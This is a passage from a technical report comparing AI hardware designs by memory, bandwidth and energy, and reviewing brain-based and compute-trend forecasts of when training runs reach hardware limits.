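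Memory capacity is the main obstacle to wider use. The wafer is already full, so more SRAM would leave less room for arithmetic. Kimi K3's parameters take 1.4 TB in 4-bit format, which fits on five Rubin GPUs but needs at least 32 wafers. *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) claims speeds of 1,000 to over 2,000 tokens per second for models of this size.

Customers also have to manage a second kind of system. Analysts quoted in Network World's *Cerebras reimagines AI cluster design with switchless CS-4 architecture* point out that the direct links between wafers connect only Cerebras machines and that the company's software assigns the work. They add that direct links offer fewer ways to route around a failure than a network with switches.

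### One model in both kinds of memory

Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama models allow a comparison between HBM and on-chip memory. The American company Groq made a chip called the LPU with about 230 MB of SRAM and no HBM. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that a Llama model of this size needs about 576 LPUs in nine racks, which generate about 300 tokens per second for each user. The chips have 132 GB of SRAM in total, but the parameters take 140 GB in 16-bit format. The table therefore assumes 8-bit parameters, which take 70 GB, except in the last row.

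| Hardware | Where the parameters are | Chips | Tokens per second for one user | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | HBM | 1 | 48 | bandwidth ceiling |
| Rubin | HBM | 1 | 274 | bandwidth ceiling |
| Rubin | HBM | 8 | 690 | limit at 9 µs per multiplication and exchange |
| Groq LPU | SRAM | 576 | about 300 | reported |
| Cerebras WSE-2 | SRAM | 4 | 840 | scaled up from some layers of a similar model |

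The last row shows He and colleagues' result for Qwen2-72B in 16-bit format. They ran only some of its layers because the whole model would need four wafers. The three crossings between wafers would take five microseconds each, which should add only about 1% to the time per token.

According to the same review, the LPUs were about ten times as fast as an H100, but they used hundreds of times as many chips. The LPU in the table is Groq's first generation, however, and HBM has since become much faster. A single Rubin could come close to the LPUs' speed if it read its memory at the full rate.

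More memory bandwidth would not help the LPUs. Working in parallel, they could read all the parameters in 1.5 microseconds, but they take about 3,300 microseconds per token. Most of that time must go to arithmetic, passing results along and waiting for them.

On-chip memory also leaves less room for users' conversations. The model's key-value cache takes 328 KB per token in 16-bit format. After storing the parameters, one Rubin has 218 GB left, enough for about 665,000 tokens, while the 576 LPUs together have 62 GB left, enough for about 190,000.

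The LPUs use 1 to 3 joules per token, according to the review. An H100 uses 6.5 joules just to read the parameters once, but one read can serve a batch of ten users, which brings the reading energy down to 0.65 joules per token. On-chip memory is therefore most attractive when customers will pay for speed. NVIDIA evidently expects such customers, since in December 2025 it licensed Groq's technology for a reported $20 billion and hired Groq's core engineers.

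### Optical links and shorter delays

Electrical signals fade quickly in copper at high data rates, so the fastest links between GPUs stay within a rack. Optical fibre carries data much further. In most data centres, a plug-in module at the edge of the machine turns electrical signals into light, so the signals must first cross the circuit board. Co-packaged optics moves this conversion into the processor's package.

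Lightmatter, an American start-up, claims a bandwidth of 114 terabits per second for its Passage M1000, a base layer with built-in optical channels that sits beneath the processors. That is about 14 TB/s for the whole package, almost five times the 3 TB/s of a Rubin GPU's links within the rack, but several processors can share it. The review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* classes the M1000 as an early product. It gives no measured energy per bit for the M1000 or for the similar links that Celestial AI and Ayar Labs are developing.

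Of the designs in this section, optical links could help training the most. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations, connecting all H100s at NVLink speed made the largest efficient training run 20 times as large.

Optics does little to reduce delay, because the signal still has to cover the distance, and switching and converting between electrical and optical signals add time. But fibre can reduce the number of hops by connecting more chips directly.

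Ma and Patterson recommend designing interconnects for low latency, even where this reduces bandwidth, because the messages in text generation are small and frequent. They suggest layouts with fewer hops, switches that add up partial results in transit, and chips that put small incoming messages straight into SRAM. Cutting latency tenfold would raise the latency limit on training a hundredfold.

Some companies also want to compute with light. A mesh of optical channels can multiply a vector by a matrix as light passes through it. In 2021 researchers demonstrated a device that performed 11 trillion operations per second. But noise limits the precision, and the conversions between light and electricity use most of the energy. No practical optical memory exists, so the parameters would still have to come from electronic chips.

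### Computing inside the memory

A DRAM chip reads data internally much faster than its external pins can carry it. Samsung's HBM-PIM exploits this difference by placing small arithmetic units next to the memory banks, the blocks that make up a DRAM chip. The company quotes bandwidths of 4.92 TB/s inside the chip and 1.23 TB/s at its pins, a fourfold difference.

Tests with language models have been small. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* cites a prototype that generated 348 tokens per second with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, about 1.6 times as fast as an A100 on the parts of the job limited by memory bandwidth. SK Hynix reports that its own prototype generated 330 tokens per second with a 6.7-billion-parameter model. AttAcc, a research design for a 175-billion-parameter model, leaves most of the work on GPUs and moves only attention, which batching can't speed up, into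 the memory. It is up to 2.8 times as fast as a conventional system with the same memory capacity.

Ma and Patterson doubt that this approach suits data centres. Software has to split the model into pieces of 32 to 64 MB that rarely need to interact, whereas a separate processing chip close to the memory can work with pieces about a thousand times larger. Logic made in a DRAM factory is also slow and uses a lot of power, and the arithmetic units take up space that could be used for storage at a time when models need more storage. They consider the idea more plausible for phones, which run small models for one user.

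Analogue designs combine storage and arithmetic in a single component. Each parameter is stored as the conductance of an element where two wires cross. The program applies a voltage to each row, the current through each element is voltage times conductance, and the currents add up along each column. The array therefore multiplies a vector by a matrix in one step without moving the parameters.

Size and accuracy limit these arrays. According to *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest programmable array stores about a million parameters, and a chip with several arrays stores fewer than 100 million. A trillion-parameter model would need more than 10,000 such chips. The elements are hard to set accurately and can be rewritten only a limited number of times, which is a serious drawback for training because every update changes every parameter. The circuits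 must also convert signals between digital and analogue form. Roy argues in *AI is hitting a wall* that many AI models can tolerate small errors in such hardware, but he gives no measurements for a large language model.

IBM's NorthPole avoids the accuracy problem by keeping digital memory and arithmetic side by side on one chip. On image recognition, it achieved up to five times the energy efficiency of an H100. IBM is still moving it towards production.

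### Neuromorphic machines

Neuromorphic machines process spikes as they arrive and store each synapse near the circuits that use it. SpiNNaker, built at the University of Manchester, does this with many simple processor cores and a network designed for very small messages. The best comparison with ordinary hardware uses the model of one square millimetre of cortex described earlier. Senk and colleagues list the energy each machine used per synaptic event (one spike arriving at one synapse).

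| Machine | Real-time factor | Energy per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker, 6 boards (2018) | 20 | 4.4 µJ |
| SpiNNaker, 12 boards (2019) | 1 | 0.60 µJ |
| Server with two ordinary processors (2022) | 0.67 | 0.33 µJ |
| One NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card (2023) | 0.27 | 0.074 µJ |
| neuroAIx, 35 reprogrammable chips (2023) | 0.05 | 0.048 µJ |

SpiNNaker's chips stayed the same, so its improvement came from better software. The graphics card has since overtaken it, but through much newer manufacturing (a 5-nanometre process, compared with SpiNNaker's 130-nanometre one). SpiNNaker 2, the successor to SpiNNaker, uses a 22-nanometre process and has 152 cores per chip, but Senk and colleagues list no result for it.

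neuroAIx shows what a purpose-built network can do about delay. It finishes each time step of a tenth of a millisecond in five microseconds, while ordinary server processors need longer than that just to exchange their spikes. Its energy per event is still about 700,000 times the brain's, counted in the same way. If that energy stayed the same at human scale, a real-time simulation with 100 trillion synapses would draw about 14 MW.

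The largest neuromorphic machines hold far fewer synapses than that. Intel's Hala Point, which Sandia National Laboratories received in 2024, has 1.15 billion neurons on 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. At Intel's maximum of 120 million synapses per chip, it can store about 138 billion synapses. China's Darwin Monkey has more than 2 billion neurons and 100 billion synapses on 960 chips and draws about 2,000 watts, according to its makers. A thousand of them would have about as many synapses as a human brain and, if the links between them drew no power, would use 2 MW, about a seventeenth of what CerebroSim's nodes draw.

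Low power has been the attraction from the start. Stanford University's Neurogrid (2014) simulated a million neurons in real time using about three watts. Its analogue circuits imitated the currents in a neuron, and neighbouring neurons shared synapse circuits to save space. IBM's TrueNorth, a single digital chip from the same year, had a million neurons and 256 million synapses and drew 65 milliwatts.

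Language models are poorly suited to this hardware because a spiking chip saves energy when most neurons are silent, and nearly all of a language model's activations change with every token. Developers can convert an ordinary network into a spiking one, but it then needs many time steps to approximate each activation. The largest version of SpikeGPT, the first spiking model to generate text, has 216 million parameters. Its developers report about five times lower energy use on suitable chips. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* concludes that no current neuromorphic chip can run a leading language model, and that training large spiking models remains an open problem. Neuromorphic hardware is mainly used for research, apart from some very low-power chips for sensors and wearable devices.

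### Parameters fixed in the circuit

If a model will never change, a manufacturer can build its parameters into the chip. Circuits that hold fixed numbers are smaller than rewritable memory, and the chip never has to fetch the parameters from elsewhere.

Taalas, a start-up, has built a chip called HC1 that runs only Llama 3.1 8B. Wright and colleagues cite a reported speed of about 10,000 tokens per second for each user, roughly ten times that of GPU systems, at about a tenth of the power, but they give no independent test. At 8 billion parameters per chip, a trillion-parameter model would need 125 chips, and passing results between them would reintroduce delays.

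The design study *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) predicts much larger gains from storing a model's parameters in the pattern of the chip's metal wires. The predicted throughput is 5,555 times that of an H100, and the predicted energy efficiency is 1,047 times as high. The usual objection to such chips is cost, because a new model needs new photomasks, the stencils that print each layer. The study estimates that its method would cut the photomask cost 112-fold.

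Fixing the parameters doesn't eliminate the key-value cache, because the chip has to write a new one for every conversation. Wright and colleagues point out that long texts would therefore still need a lot of ordinary memory traffic. The chip also can't train a model, and it becomes obsolete when the developer releases a better one. Wright and colleagues argue that a new chip each year could keep pace with major releases.

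Wright and colleagues propose letting a physical material do the whole calculation. In their example, light passes through a block of glass whose fine structure encodes the parameters, each in a cube about one wavelength wide. At a wavelength of one micrometre, a trillion parameters would fit in a cubic centimetre. They consider even 10¹⁵ parameters plausible, but their figures are rough calculations. A developer would also still have to train a model of that size on other hardware.

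### The designs compared

| Design | Limit relaxed | Measured gain | Remaining limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 | memory bandwidth | 2.3 to 2.7 times HBM3E per stack (makers' figures) | heat, stack height, supply |
| High-bandwidth flash | memory capacity | none yet; about tenfold expected | slow small reads, few rewrites |
| DRAM stacked on the processor | memory bandwidth, energy per bit | 77 to 83% less energy per bit (reported); language models only simulated | heat |
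| Wafer-scale chips | memory bandwidth | 32 times the speed and 1.4 times the energy efficiency of an A100 (independent) | capacity, delay across the wafer |
| Co-packaged optical links | link bandwidth and reach | 114 terabits per second per package (maker's figure) | delay |
| Digital computing in memory | memory bandwidth | 1.6 times an A100 on part of the work, with a small model | weak arithmetic, small memory banks |
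| Analogue arrays | memory traffic for parameters | none for large language models | precision, size, rewriting |
| Neuromorphic machines | delay and energy in spiking models | neuroAIx: 5 times as fast as a GPU, with a third less energy | synapse capacity, poor fit with language models |
| Parameters fixed in the circuit | memory bandwidth, energy | about 10 times the speed at a tenth of the power (reported) | key-value cache, new chip for each model |

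## Forecasts that compare computers with the brain

The human brain is the only working example of human-level intelligence, so forecasters have long used it to estimate how much computing AI will need. In the classic argument, they estimate how much computing a brain does, extend the trend in computer prices, and find the year when that much computing becomes affordable. That year can differ depending on whether they try to match the brain's arithmetic, memory or communication. It also depends on whether they want to copy the brain's cells or only do its tasks, since copying the cells may take far more computing.

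### Moravec's retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known early estimate. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs did a similar job.

1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second.
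3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing speed against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at about a thirtieth of that speed. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no separate measurement of that share, so the check is weak.

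He also estimated the brain's memory at 100 TB, assuming one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses. Computers had long been built with about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, and his estimates for the brain had the same ratio. He could therefore give one date for both speed and memory, and he expected cheap machines to match the brain in the 2020s.

AI chips have far less memory relative to their speed than Moravec's ratio implies. If one FLOP counts as one instruction, a Rubin GPU has 40 times the speed he thought necessary, but holding 100 TB in HBM takes about 350 of these GPUs, or five racks.

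Moravec's earlier forecasts had a mixed record. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that he first put the brain at 10¹² operations per second and, in the late 1970s, expected a supercomputer to reach that in about 20 years. Supercomputers did so by 1998, but human-level AI didn't follow. By then he had raised the target twice, to 10¹³ and then 10¹⁴. The last increase came largely from scaling up from the retina to the whole brain by volume instead of by number of neurons.

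His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought instead that existing computers were already fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs.

### Carlsmith's range

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts for the funder Open Philanthropy and considered four methods:

- The mechanistic method models the brain's signals. Between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses each second, and at 1 to 100 FLOP each this gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.
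- The functional method scales up from a part of the brain that software can imitate, as Moravec did.
- The limit method uses the brain's energy supply. At 20 watts and the Landauer limit, a brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.
- The communication method starts from how much information the brain's cells exchange. Carlsmith covers it only briefly.

He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, given the right software, and sees a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. He warns that his choice of experts may have favoured low figures. Neuroscientists also disagree about the burden of proof. Some accept a simple model of a neuron until someone shows that it leaves out something important, while others first want proof that each simplification leaves out nothing important.

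Carlsmith assumes enough memory and bandwidth to keep the arithmetic units busy, so these figures don't show which real computers could match a brain. A quarter of a Rubin GPU provides 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but holding Moravec's 100 TB in memory takes 350 GPUs.

### Levels of detail

Forecasts for copying the brain's cells vary much more. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, list 11 levels of detail and estimate when $1 million would buy enough hardware for several of them. For arithmetic speed, they give one date based on supercomputers and another based on ordinary computers, because supercomputers were improving faster.

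| Level of detail | Memory | Year for memory | Arithmetic (FLOP/s) | Year for arithmetic (fast / slow trend) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 50 TB | by 2008 | 10¹⁵ | 2008 / 2023 |
| Spiking neurons | 8,000 TB | 2019 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 / 2042 |
| Electrical activity within neurons | 10,000 TB | 2019 | 10²² | 2033 / 2068 |
| Cell chemistry | 10⁶ TB | 2029 | 10²⁵ | 2044 / 2087 |
| Single molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ TB | 2069 | 10⁴³ | 2111 / 2201 |

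A budget of $1 billion would bring the memory dates forward by 14 years and the arithmetic dates by 11 or 19 years. The table's entries are rough. For example, updating each of the 10¹⁵ synapses in the spiking model 1,000 times a second, at 10 FLOP per update, would take 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, ten times the figure in the table.

Prices from 2020 provide a partial test. By then, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s should have cost less than $1 million on the fast trend and about $3 billion on the slow trend. Carlsmith lists NVIDIA's V100 chip at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for about $10,000, so 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would cost $100 million for the chips alone. The supercomputer Fugaku reached 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for about $1 billion, which scales to $2.5 billion for 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. General-purpose supercomputing had therefore followed the slow trend, while AI chips delivered more computation per dollar by using less precise numbers.

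Sandberg and Bostrom noticed that memory was growing faster than the speed of access to it, but they give no date for when memory bandwidth would be sufficient. A simulator that updated all 8,000 TB of the spiking model 1,000 times a second would have to read 8 × 10¹⁸ bytes per second. The 18,432 LineShine nodes that ran CerebroSim have a combined HBM bandwidth of only 1/54 of that, although their peak arithmetic speed is more than twice the 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in the table. Simulators avoid most of this traffic by reading only the synapses of neurons that have just fired.

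### Counting signals instead of arithmetic

The research group AI Impacts proposed comparing communication directly. The Graph500 benchmark measures how fast a computer can follow the links of a huge random network, in traversed edges per second (TEPS). AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) treats each spike arriving at a synapse as one traversed edge:

TEPS = number of synapses × average spikes per second

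Multiplying the brain's 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second gives an estimate of 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ traversed edges per second (TEPS). This estimate leaves out signals within neurons and assumes that following a link is about as hard as delivering a spike. The brain also has many more links per node than the benchmark's networks.

In 2014 the American supercomputer Sequoia held the record, at 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS. This was just above the low end of the estimated range for the brain, although Sequoia's peak arithmetic speed was about 20 times Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. In late 2025 NVIDIA reported 4.1 × 10¹⁴ TEPS on 8,192 H100s. One H100 roughly matches Carlsmith's estimate at its 16-bit peak, but matching the brain's communication would take between 360 and 12,800 H100s at the TEPS per GPU of that run.

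AI Impacts expected the price of TEPS (traversed edges per second) to fall tenfold every four years. At that rate, the cost of matching the brain's TEPS would drop below $100 an hour sometime between about 2022 and 2029. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, that many TEPS would cost $720 to $26,000 an hour on the system NVIDIA used for its run. Cheaper systems may exist, but this one's price per TEPS is about a sixth of the 2015 figure, whereas the forecast implied a fall of several hundredfold.

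An example shows why the two measures differ so much. Suppose a brain has 10¹⁴ synapses and each receives one spike per second. A real-time simulation must then process 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second. The table compares this load with CerebroSim's 18,432 nodes, using network figures from Feng and colleagues. It assumes that each event requires one addition and a separate 4-byte entry sent across the network.

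| Resource | Available per second | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 0.005% |
| Arithmetic that CerebroSim sustained | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 0.4% |
| Network at full speed | 3.7 PB | 11% |
| Network with 357-byte messages | 0.16 PB | about 250% |

Even at 100 FLOP per event, processing the events would use less than half a per cent of the machine's peak FLOP/s. That peak equals about 2,200 brains at Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, but the network could carry the traffic of nine brains at best, and of less than half a brain if it sends small messages.

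CerebroSim's larger messages avoid much of this loss, but some spikes then cross the network up to three times. CerebroSim also appears to send more copies of each spike than the example assumes, because an average process broadcasts to about 19,000 others, while an average neuron has about 1,200 synapses.

### From a brain to a training run

Running an AI system takes much less computation than training it. Carlsmith cites an image classifier that needs 10¹⁰ FLOP per image but took 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. In 2020 his colleague Ajeya Cotra built a forecast around this difference in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a draft report for Open Philanthropy. The report estimates when a developer could afford to train "transformative" AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

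1. Start with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and allow the AI about ten times as much, 10¹⁶.
2. Estimate how many training examples a model of that size needs, and how long each lasts before the model gets feedback on how well it did.
3. Multiply FLOP per second by seconds per example and by the number of examples.
4. Estimate how much training a developer can buy each year, given falling chip prices, better algorithms and growing budgets.
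5. Find the year when the affordable amount reaches the required amount.

The compute needed for training depends heavily on how long each example lasts. With 10¹⁴ examples, a number chosen here for illustration, training takes 10³⁰ FLOP if each example lasts one second and 10³⁶ FLOP if each lasts 12 days.

Cotra also considered other anchors. The lifetime anchor, about 10²⁴ FLOP, is the computing a brain does in about 30 years at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The evolution anchor, about 10⁴¹ FLOP, is the computing done by the nervous systems of our ancestors. A third anchor uses the size of the human genome to set the number of parameters. She gave each anchor a weight and arrived at a median date of around 2050.

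Two of the steps assume that memory and interconnect keep pace. Step 1 adopts Carlsmith's assumption that the arithmetic units never wait for data. Step 4 prices computing by the FLOP, so it assumes that developers can use about the same share of peak speed however large the run becomes.

The limits calculated earlier were 10²⁹ to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP for efficient training on current racks, and 2 × 10³¹ to 2 × 10³³ FLOP for the limit set by latency. A requirement of 10³⁰ FLOP is within reach of current hardware, but 10³⁶ is far beyond it unless better algorithms reduce the requirement. These limits would delay the later dates in Cotra's forecast much more than the early ones.

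Memory would also affect the cost of running the finished model. If it used all its parameters for every token and produced ten tokens per second using 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, it would have 5 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Storing them in 16-bit format would take about 3,500 Rubin GPUs, while the arithmetic for one copy would need only two or three. The owner would have to serve well over a thousand users at once to keep the chips busy.

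### Objections and revisions

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that evolution and engineers solve problems so differently that the amount of computing the brain uses is little help in estimating how much AI will need. He thought people would probably build advanced AI with methods unknown in 2020, and that forecasters can't predict such discoveries by assuming algorithms improve at a smooth rate. He also noted that earlier forecasts of this kind, including Moravec's, had failed.

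Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors are most useful as a rough upper bound. If known methods would work with enough computing, AI should arrive by the time that computing is affordable, and new methods could only bring the date forward. This reasonably answers the point about unknown methods, but the bound holds only if developers can carry out such large runs. It also assumes that known methods would work at that scale, which no estimate of the brain's FLOP/s can establish.

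Training runs have already tested the simplest form of the lifetime anchor. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 40 times the anchor, and the model wasn't transformative in Cotra's sense. She had expected machine learning to need considerably more computation than a brain performs in a human lifetime, so this counts against only the most optimistic version of the anchor.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast earlier, to about 2040. One of her main reasons was that AI able to automate AI research might be enough to transform the world, and developers might be able to train it on fairly short tasks. Her estimate of the brain's computing power had little to do with the change, which suggests that the choice of anchor matters more than the FLOP/s figure.

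### Emulation as a separate route

Emulation means copying an existing brain instead of training a new system. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) requires an emulation to reproduce the brain's outputs and also, at a chosen level of detail, its internal causes and effects. Building one requires scans of the brain's structure, recordings of its activity, and a way to turn both into a working model.

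Opinion about the main obstacle to brain emulation has shifted. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought that a lack of computing power and of money for scanning facilities was most likely to hold it back. Zanichelli and colleagues now think the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammal brains are memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth rather than arithmetic, and they consider the lack of data a more fundamental problem. A companion summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), ranks the lack of experimental data as a bigger obstacle than hardware or algorithms.

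Work on the roundworm *C. elegans* suggests that computing power alone is not enough to simulate a nervous system. The worm has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. A detailed electrical model needs roughly 1,000 FLOP per neuron for each millisecond of activity, or about 0.3 billion FLOP/s for the whole worm, far less than a phone can do. Yet Carlsmith notes that, as of 2020, no simulated worm behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Zanichelli and colleagues describe newer models that reproduce specific behaviours. The map and the computing power have both been available for decades, so the missing part is a way to turn the map into an accurate model.

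Researchers still lack a wiring map of larger brains. To make one, they photograph very thin slices of brain with an electron microscope, software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Correcting the local branches of one difficult mouse neuron takes about 40 hours, or $400 at $10 an hour. In a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex with about 100,000 neurons, people have fully checked only about 1,700.

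Checking the human brain's 86 billion neurons at $400 each would cost $34 trillion. A new AI system called PATHFINDER reportedly makes checking 84 times as productive, which would cut the cost to about $400 billion, but its developers tested it on high-quality images, and the result needs confirmation on other data. The companion summary extends the trend to about $1 per neuron by 2030. Storing the scan looks more manageable, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human brain would need up to 100 exabytes (an exabyte is 1,000 PB) before backups, and the largest data centres already store several exabytes.

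A complete map would still leave out much of the information needed for a model. Electron microscopy shows little about which receptors and ion channels a cell has, and these affect how strongly a synapse acts and how easily a neuron fires. Researchers can try to infer the missing values from recordings, but different sets of values can produce the same recorded activity. To distinguish between them, researchers need to stimulate or silence chosen neurons and see how the others respond.

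No one has yet recorded every spike from nearly all the neurons of any animal at once. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* calls such a recording plausible in the coming years for animals with fewer than a million neurons. For mammals, Zanichelli and colleagues expect scanning to stay well ahead of recording, so modellers will have to learn to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules. They recommend developing this method first in worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies, where researchers can collect all the data from the same animal.

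Faster hardware alone would help with parts of this work. On Sandberg and Bostrom's trends, making arithmetic ten times cheaper brings their dates forward by about four to six years. Faster hardware would also let researchers run more powerful tracing software, test more settings for each model, and simulate the hours of activity that learning requires. They would still have to measure the molecules and record the neurons in living animals.

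## Forecasts that follow the growth of computing power

Forecasters now rely less on comparisons with the brain, because they can measure what AI systems do. They project how much computing power developers will have, estimate what a model trained with it could do, and find the year when such a model would be capable enough.

### From chips to a date

A forecast of this kind has four steps.

1. Chips, memory, bandwidth and power determine how many FLOP a developer can use for training.
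2. Algorithmic progress lets later models do more with each FLOP. Multiplying training compute by this gain gives effective compute.
3. A fitted curve converts effective compute into a capability, such as the length of task a model can complete.
4. The forecaster chooses a level of capability, such as fully automated programming, and finds when the curve reaches it.

The growth rates in the first two steps multiply. In Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold. Together they imply that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the growth of about 5-fold a year measured for leading language models since 2020. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

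For the third step, many forecasters use the time horizon defined by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. The time horizon is the length of the tasks that an agent completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long they take skilled people. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that the horizon grows with about the 0.45 power of effective compute. When effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the horizon therefore becomes 3.4 times as long each year and doubles about every seven months. METR found the same doubling time for 2019 to 2025.

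Analysts can count chip sales and estimate a site's power from satellite images, but their evidence for algorithmic progress is weaker because they have to infer it from test results. Whitfill and colleagues estimate this progress at 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

The link between compute and capability can also change. Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability index, whose top score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. Reasoning, a new way of training and using models, more than doubled the rate, although training compute was already growing quickly. The level chosen in the fourth step is a judgement, because nobody knows which score corresponds to fully automated programming.

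### Where training compute stands

The largest training run with a published estimate is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Developers of closed models publish few figures, so outsiders often estimate training compute from remarks about cost or from similar models. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, with a plausible range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. It based this on Anthropic's suggestion that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Epoch AI labels its estimate for the larger Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, "Speculative".

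Nesov (2026) gives a higher, unofficial estimate for 2026 in *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*. He puts the largest training run at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and thinks it probably produced Anthropic's Mythos 5. He infers this from the computing capacity he believes companies have, and Anthropic has not confirmed it. He expects the largest run to reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 and 2.2 × 10²⁹ in 2031.

In November 2024, Epoch AI expected training runs to reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the efficiency limit it had calculated for H100 clusters, in around three years. The largest known run was then about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the quoted growth of 4- to 5-fold a year, the 400-fold increase would take 3.7 to 4.3 years, so the forecast was optimistic even when it was made. Reaching 10²⁸ FLOP, half that limit, would take 3.3 to 3.8 years.

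Two years later, the largest published estimate is ten times as high, and Nesov's is 26 times. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would reach 10²⁸ FLOP in mid-2027 and 2 × 10²⁸ late that year. Nesov's figures imply 10²⁸ around the end of 2027. The old forecast could therefore be roughly right for 10²⁸, but 2 × 10²⁸ looks more likely in 2028.

The planned sites fit those dates. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, more than any other known site, although New Carlisle has more electrical power. At 40% of its 16-bit peak, Colossus 2 could do about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months. Meta's Hyperion site should have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, enough for 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP under the same assumptions.

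### What a higher limit buys

If training compute grows by a factor g each year, raising a hardware limit by a factor k delays the date when runs reach it by

years = log k ÷ log g

If training compute grows 5-fold a year, a hundredfold higher limit is reached 2.9 years later. Even a large error in estimating a limit therefore shifts the date by only a few years. Estimates of the limit for efficient training on current racks range from 10²⁹ to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, a factor of 30, but runs growing at this rate would cross that range in about two years.

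The growth rate itself has a larger effect. The table shows several rates and what could cause them.

| Growth per year | Possible cause | Years for a factor of 10 | Years for a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | the trend since 2020 continues | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 3.6× | training runs stop getting longer | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 2.5× | the largest run grows only as fast as new chip capacity | 2.5 | 5.0 |
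| 2× | chip supply or budgets grow more slowly | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 1.49× | training budgets stop growing | 5.8 | 11.5 |

The second row could apply soon. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. If the trend continues, training runs will reach nine months around 2027, though developers could respond by using more chips.

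The third row reflects how much of the world's computing capacity one training run can use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If it spent a tenth of that on the final training of its models, those runs took about 1% of the world total. If runs grow 5-fold a year and supply grows 2.5-fold, their share would double every year and reach about a third after five years. A leading company's training runs can therefore grow faster than the world's supply for several years, but not indefinitely.

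Nesov's estimates include a slowdown, from 3.9-fold growth a year between 2026 and 2028 to 2.2-fold between 2028 and 2031. In an earlier essay, *Slowdown After 2028*, he expected compute to grow a third to a quarter as fast after 2027–2029. At that pace, repeating the scaling of the six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years.

The next table starts with Grok 4 in mid-2025 and gives the year when runs would reach each of the limits calculated earlier.

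| Limit | 5× a year | 2.5× a year | 2× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, efficient training on H100s | 2027 | 2029 | 2030 |
| 10²⁹ FLOP, lower estimate for current racks | 2028 | 2031 | 2033 |
| 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, upper estimate for current racks | 2030 | 2035 | 2038 |
| 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, latency limit | 2032 | 2037 | 2040 |

Runs can pass the first three limits at a loss of efficiency, but not the last.

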